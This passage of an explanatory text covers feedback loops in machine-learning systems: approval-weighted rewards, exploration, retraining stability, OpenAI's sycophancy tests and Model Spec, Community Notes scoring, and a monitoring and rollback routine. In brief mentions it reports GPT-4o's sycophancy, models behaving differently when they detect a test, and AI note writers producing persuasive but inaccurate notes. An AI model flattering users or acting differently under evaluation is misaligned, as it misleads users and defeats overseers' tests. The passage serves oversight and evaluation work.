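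A milder option is to limit the signal's weight. Suppose a reward is a quality score plus a weight times an approval score. Answer A scores 8 for quality and 4 for approval, and answer B scores 6 and 9. With a weight of 0.2, A gets the higher reward, 8.8 to 7.8, but with a weight of 0.5, B does, 10.5 to 10. The order flips at 0.4. A small weight doesn't fully prevent approval from outweighing quality, because a pair of answers with the same gap in quality but a bigger gap in approval would flip at a smaller weight.

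A cap on approval guarantees that a large enough lead in quality always wins. If approval can add only 0 to 1 point, an answer that scores over 1 point higher on quality wins, however much users prefer the other one. This guarantee depends on how well the score measures quality, though. If the developer also trains the quality score on users' ratings, approval affects that score too, and the cap doesn't limit this effect.

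Limits also have to apply to the signals combined. Suppose the main reward signal has a weight of 1 and a team tests three new signals, each with a weight of 0.3. Adding any one of them leaves the main signal with 77 per cent of the total weight, but adding all three leaves it with 53 per cent. This is one way changes that look harmless separately can weaken a restraint when combined, as OpenAI believes happened before the GPT-4o rollback.

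A third kind of limit caps each person's contribution to the data. If 10 of 1,000 users each send 50 ratings and the rest send one, those 10 users supply a third of the data. Counting at most 5 ratings from each user cuts their share to about 5 per cent. The drawback is that a user with 50 different complaints has no more influence than a user with five.

Regularisation and correction by observation rate, both described earlier, also weaken links. They act on the whole model or data set, whereas a cap acts on one signal that the developer already distrusts.

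### Exploration

Exploration means sometimes showing an item the model would not choose, to learn about it. It helps with loops in which a low estimate prevents the observations that would correct it.

Suppose a platform has an established video that 10 per cent of viewers click on, and a new one that 15 per cent would click on. Only one of the first 20 people to see the new video clicks on it, so the platform estimates its click rate at 5 per cent. About one in six such videos would get one click or none from their first 20 viewers. If the platform always shows the video with the higher estimate, it will never show the new one again, so the estimate will stay at 5 per cent.

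Suppose the platform gives the new video a random 2 per cent of its 10,000 daily displays. After one day, the video has had 200 more displays and about 30 more clicks. Its estimated click rate rises to 14 per cent (31 clicks in 220 displays), with a margin of error of about five points. After a second day, the platform can be fairly sure that the new video is better.

If the 5 per cent estimate for the new video had been right, the test would have lost 10 clicks a day out of 1,000. Because the video is better than that, switching to it gains about 500 clicks a day. The main argument for exploring is that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. This advantage shrinks when there are many candidates, since 200 displays a day spread over 10,000 new videos would give each of them one display every 50 days. Platforms therefore tend to test items whose estimates are uncertain and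 possibly high, instead of testing all items evenly.

Exploration only works if people see the items being explored. If the ranker places an explored video at the bottom of a page, the platform records a display that nobody saw, and the low estimate looks confirmed. Developers should log which displays were random and how likely each was, because these are the only displays that the model's estimates did not determine. Exploration is only acceptable where a bad choice does little harm, so a lender can make some loans at random, but a hospital can't withdraw treatment at random.

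### Evaluation data that the model has not touched

A developer also needs test cases that the loop has not shaped. The model's output must not have influenced which cases are in the set, the people who labelled them or the outcomes. Records held back from the live system usually don't qualify, because the model's output has influenced which cases they include.

Developers can detect a feedback loop that is not visible from either figure alone by comparing a model's accuracy on live data with its accuracy on data it has not influenced. If accuracy over a year rises from 90 to 92 per cent on live data but falls from 90 to 85 per cent on the untouched data, the model is getting better at predicting outcomes it has helped to produce. A change in the population can produce the same gap if the untouched data is old, so developers have to refresh that data by the same independent method.

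Held-out test data also become less reliable when a team uses them to choose between models. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good models on 400 cases, and each has a true error rate of 10 per cent. Chance typically moves each result by about 1.5 points. If the models' test errors are independent, the best result will, on average, look about 2.8 points better than that model's true error rate. Because the team used the test set to choose the model, the set no longer gives an unbiased estimate of its error rate. A second test set, used only for the launch decision, avoids this problem for a while.

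### What researchers have tested over repeated retraining

Most proposed remedies for recommenders have never been tested in a feedback loop. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies used fixed data sets and never updated the model. Their review screened 347 papers and kept the 24 that had tested a remedy in a simulation with retraining or on live users, though two of these were not about recommenders.

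| How the study tested the remedy | Studies | Measured only performance | Measured fairness, alone or as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation only | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Live A/B test only | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Performance here mostly means measures such as click rates. Seven of the ten studies with live users measured only performance, which is a serious gap because a harmful loop can also raise clicks. To test a loop that works through retraining, a live test must run long enough and keep the two groups' training data separate, but the table can't show whether these tests did so.

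Seventeen of the 24 remedies changed the training, for example by reweighting examples, adding a penalty or changing what the model is trained to maximise. Only two changed the data before training, and three adjusted the output afterwards. Two of the studies with live users tested exploration, one of them in advertising, and both measured only performance.

Stoecker and colleagues also cite simulations in which a remedy worked at first but failed after many rounds of retraining, so a test on a fixed data set is weak evidence for any of these methods. They found no widely used simulator, so the results are hard to compare, and the review doesn't establish which remedy works best. They add that amplifying a good item's popularity can be beneficial. A remedy that flattens all popularity would remove that benefit along with the harm.

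### Retraining rules that settle under strong influence

The early guarantees for retraining required a model's influence on people to be weak. Two papers from 2026 drop this requirement by changing the retraining rule.

The first change is to fit each new model to all past data instead of only the latest round. In the earlier example, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining on only the latest round makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If the developer predicts the average of all past outcomes instead, the predictions go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and approach one half.

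The second change is to keep all these models and choose one at random each time a prediction is needed. Farina and Perdomo call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. They prove that the mixture's shortfall, in expectation, is at most

$$\frac{G^2}{2\gamma}\cdot\frac{\ln T+1}{T}$$

after $T$ rounds, where $\gamma$ is the curvature of the loss, as before, and $G$ is its steepest slope. In the example, the first fraction equals 1, so the shortfall is at most 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond to predictions. It works because the retraining rule keeps its average loss close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever data arrive.

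In this example the outcomes keep switching between 0 and 1, but the developer no longer has a reason to keep overreacting. The average squared error approaches 0.25, compared with 1 under ordinary retraining. Settling the predictions doesn't guarantee better outcomes, though. When the hospital described earlier retrained on all its past records, its predictions settled, but more patients died than if it had kept the first model. Old data can also preserve old errors, as happens when generated text stays in a training pool.

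Finding a stable mixture this way can take a great many deployments, each of which exposes people to another model. Farina and Perdomo reduce the number in their second paper. Their method deploys a model, measures which direction of change would lower the loss on the resulting data, and uses the answer to rule out part of the remaining range of settings. After enough cuts, it calculates how often to use each deployed model. The number of deployments grows roughly as

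$$d\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of adjustable settings and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall. For 10 settings and a shortfall of 0.01, this is about 46, leaving out constants and smaller factors. A shortfall of 0.0001 takes only twice as many. The older guarantee for general bowl-shaped or straight-line losses grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 10,000 for a shortfall of 0.01. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, for small shortfalls, no method can do much better in the worst case.

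A large platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that rate, a simple score with 10 settings could reach a stable mixture in a year or two, but a model with a million settings would need millions of deployments. The theorem also requires a convex loss, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Large neural networks don't meet that condition, and without it a stable mixture may not exist.

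Randomising has a social drawback that isn't part of the mathematical analysis. Two students with identical records might get different predictions, and so different help, because the school's software picked different models. When the response is weak and smooth enough for the earlier theorems to apply, the developer can avoid this by averaging the mixture from the second method into one stable model. Averaging isn't guaranteed to give a stable model when schools or doctors act on cutoffs.

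### The parts of a balancing loop

A balancing loop needs a target, a measurement, a comparison between the two, a correction that can change the system, and a delay short enough for the correction to arrive in time. If any of these is missing, the loop is open and doesn't counteract change. In an essay reprinted in Nonprofit Quarterly, Meadows writes that the number that most often determines a system's behaviour is probably the length of a delay.

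Before GPT-4o's sycophantic update, OpenAI had tests that could stop a launch, but they dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. After the update, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process.

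The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is a broader target. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. The company also released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the document's statements as possible with few examples.

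| Part | Sycophancy test before launch | Model Spec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | A maximum rate of agreement with false claims | The behaviour the document describes |
| Measurement | Test questions and expert testers | Model Spec Evals and more specific tests |
| Comparison | The new model's rate against the maximum | Compliance for each section of the document |
| Correction | Hold back the launch | Retrain the model or revise the document |
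| Delay | None for users, because the test comes first | Until the next training run and release |

The launch test is the stronger loop because failing it has an automatic consequence. The Spec covers far more behaviour, but publishing a standard does not enforce it. OpenAI presents the evals as a way to find gaps between the models and the Spec, without tying them to a launch decision. An assessor should therefore ask which scores would stop a release and whether any score has ever stopped one.

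The October 2026 revision, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, changes the target and reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which is the fault in the thumbs-up loop. Under the revision, the model should consider how the user would respond to relevant information or more time to think, but should not treat its guess as the user's decision.

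It is also harder to measure than agreement with false claims, because a tester has to judge what a user would endorse on reflection. Mowshowitz thinks the new version is broadly similar to the old one, and objects that several principles already settle many of its new examples. A model that handles real conflicts between the values badly would still score high on tests modelled on such examples.

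### Community Notes on X

Community Notes is a public balancing loop. Volunteers on X write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the calculation in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name. A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The system predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

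$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average level and $i_u$ measures how generous the rater is. The system estimates the viewpoint terms $f_u$ and $f_n$ from the ratings alone, without asking raters about their politics. When $f_u$ and $f_n$ have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, $i_n$, measures the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In the basic version, X displays a note when $i_n$ reaches 0.40.

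Suppose raters fall into two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1, $\mu$ is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous. Of 100 raters, 90 come from the +1 camp.

| | First camp finds it helpful | Second camp finds it helpful | Simple average | Helpfulness $i_n$ | Displayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.20 | No |
| Note B | 80% | 70% | 79% | 0.45 | Yes |

Note A wins a simple vote because its supporters outnumber its critics. The formula attributes its ratings mostly to viewpoint ($f_n = 0.4$), so its helpfulness score is low. For Note B, $f_n$ is only 0.05. The real system also penalises large values of both terms, helpfulness more heavily than viewpoint, so a note needs more support than this example suggests.

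The system selects notes for agreement across viewpoints, which is not the same as truth. It may never show an accurate note on a bitterly disputed subject, and it could show a false one that appeals to both sides. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that over 90 per cent of submitted notes never appeared under a post. Some of those notes were bad, so the figure doesn't measure missed corrections.

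Corrective notes on social media posts reduce reposting once they appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note, and compared those that got one with weighted combinations of similar posts that did not. A displayed note cut later reposts by about 46 per cent, but reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12 per cent. The ratio of these figures suggests that roughly three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

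Estimates of the delay vary with the method. Bloomberg (2023) found that a typical note on false posts about the war between Israel and Hamas took more than seven hours to appear. The Institute put the average time from writing to display at 14 days in 2025, down from over 100 days in 2022. A few very slow notes can raise an average a lot, so the two figures are compatible. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear evidence that introducing the programme reduced engagement with misleading posts across the platform, and they suspected that notes came too late.

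In July 2025 X began to let AI systems write notes. Developers connect their own AI note writers, which can publish only after producing good results, and X labels their notes as AI-written. Only people rate the notes, and those ratings decide which ones appear. In February 2026 X also began to let contributors ask an AI to draft a note, which contributors then help to improve.

These changes speed up the writing, but the rating takes time too. Suppose half of a post's remaining reposts happen every five hours, writing a note takes four hours and rating it takes six. A quarter of the reposts are still to come when the note appears, so a 46 per cent cut in those reduces the total by 11.5 per cent. If an AI writes the note almost at once, the reduction rises to 20 per cent. But if so many AI notes arrive that the rating time doubles to 12 hours, the reduction falls to about 9 per cent, which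 is less than without AI. The time from post to displayed note is therefore the quantity to watch, and the number of notes written is a poor guide to it.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), a proposal for this mixed system, suggests training AI writers on people's ratings. That would add a reinforcing loop inside the balancing one, because styles that earn good ratings would become more common. The proposal acknowledges that models may learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes and that human writers may lose interest. Raters can weaken the reinforcing loop by checking sources, but would strengthen it if they responded to a confident tone.

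### How corrections fail

A correction can overshoot because of delay, as shown earlier, or because only one kind of error is measured. Suppose nine in ten of users' claims are true, and a chatbot agrees with 30 per cent of the false ones and disputes 2 per cent of the true ones. After a penalty on agreement, it agrees with 5 per cent of the false claims and disputes 20 per cent of the true ones. A sycophancy test that measures only agreement with false claims would show a large improvement, even though the share of all claims the chatbot handles wrongly has risen from 4.8 to 18.5 per cent. Every test of a correction therefore needs to be paired with a test for the opposite error.

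People have a reason to game a measurement when something depends on it. A group of raters on Community Notes could rate many notes the way the other camp does until they receive that camp's viewpoint score, and then supply the agreement that a false note needs. Developers can game a launch test without bad intent, by training a model repeatedly on problems that resemble it. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Under the revised Model Spec, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task looks like an evaluation, but developers still have to check that they do, using tests that look like ordinary use.

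Targets can drift even when nobody decides to lower them. If a company lets each release score one point lower than the last, ten releases can each pass and together lose ten points. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI's target moves by design. When training teaches behaviour that contradicts the Spec, OpenAI says it may adjust either the behaviour or the document. The document is sometimes wrong, but revising it makes the two match just as retraining does, so it's impossible to tell from the compliance score alone which one OpenAI changed.

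Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October revision of the Model Spec adjusts some default behaviour and retires much of the detailed style guidance. According to Mowshowitz, the revision also lets users override the rule on controlling side effects, which they could not do before. To tell whether the model has improved or only the standard has changed, an assessor should score the old and new models against both versions of the document.

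A quick fix can remove the pressure for a lasting one. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers are harmful, and a loop in training increases that share by a fifth with each release. The developer adds a filter that catches 90 per cent of the harmful answers. Users now see them only 0.1 per cent of the time, complaints stop, and the team postpones work on the loop. By the thirteenth release after the filter is added, almost 11 per cent of the model's answers are harmful, and users again see harmful answers about 1 per cent of the time. If the filter failed then, users would see them more than ten times as often as they did before it was added. A temporary fix is safer if it has an end date and the team keeps measuring the model's answers before they are filtered.

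### A monitoring routine

The routine below is for a chatbot that its developer retrains every month, partly on users' ratings. The thresholds are only examples, and each developer would have to set its own based on the harm at stake and the noise in the measurements.

| Quantity | Threshold | Interval | Who may stop what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with false claims, on 1,000 questions from a private pool | 3 points above a fixed baseline | Before each release, then weekly | Release manager blocks the launch or restores the previous model |
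| Rejection of true claims, on 1,000 other questions | 3 points above a fixed baseline | Before each release, then weekly | Release manager, as above |
| Largest share of the reward that approval supplies | 10 per cent | Every training run | Head of training stops the run |
| Harmful answers before filtering, in a random sample | A fifth above the baseline | Weekly | Engineer on duty restores the previous model |
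| Gap between accuracy on live and untouched data | 3 points wider than at launch | Monthly | Independent evaluator suspends retraining |
| Share of users leaving, by language and region | 1.5 times the overall rate, twice running | Monthly | Review board suspends retraining until someone has contacted users who left |

A threshold has to be wide enough that random variation seldom crosses it. If the baseline rate is 10 per cent, the difference between two samples of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A limit of 3 points then gives a false alarm in a little over 1 per cent of checks, or about one a year for two weekly tests. The same limit would miss a real rise of 3 points about half the time in any one week, so a company that can't tolerate such a rise needs more questions in each sample.

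The interval between checks depends on how fast the loop can do damage. Suppose a model's agreement with false claims is 3 points above the baseline, an excess of 5 points would be unacceptable, and the excess grows by a fifth each week. The company has just under three weeks to notice, decide and restore the old model. A monthly check would be too slow even if everyone acted immediately. *The Social Responsibility Stack* proposes a second trigger for signals such as users' reliance on a system. It fires when the signal rises too quickly, even if its level is still acceptable, which gives more time to respond to fast loops.

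The Stack gives a governance board the power to authorise a rollback, and its monitoring is meant to identify the smallest intervention that brings the system back within its limits. It does not specify numerical limits. It is right that the board should not consist only of developers, but a board that meets monthly could delay a rollback by up to a month. It is better for the board to approve the thresholds in advance and let named staff stop the system without asking. The board, which should include people who speak for users, can then decide when to restart it. A mistaken stop usually means running an older model for a few days, so the person on duty should not need to be certain before stopping the system.

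The company should also rehearse its response to a faulty model. An evaluator can put a known fault into a test copy of the model without telling anyone on duty, then time how long it takes for an alarm to sound and for someone to restore the old version. If the alarm sounds but nobody acts, the loop lacks a corrective step, and better measurement won't supply it.
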